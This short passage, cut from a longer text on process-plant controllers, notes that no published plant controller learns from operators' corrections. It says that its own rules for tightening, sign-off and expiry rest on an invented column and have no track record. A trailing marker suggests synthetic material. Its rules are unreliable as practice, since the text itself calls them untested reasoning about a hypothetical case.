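The butadiene column in Japan and the bioreactor fine-tuned overnight are also live systems, but neither is reported to learn from operators' corrections. There seems to be no published case of a process plant controller that does. The rules for tightening, sign-off and expiry are therefore based on reasoning about the invented column and have no track record in real plants.
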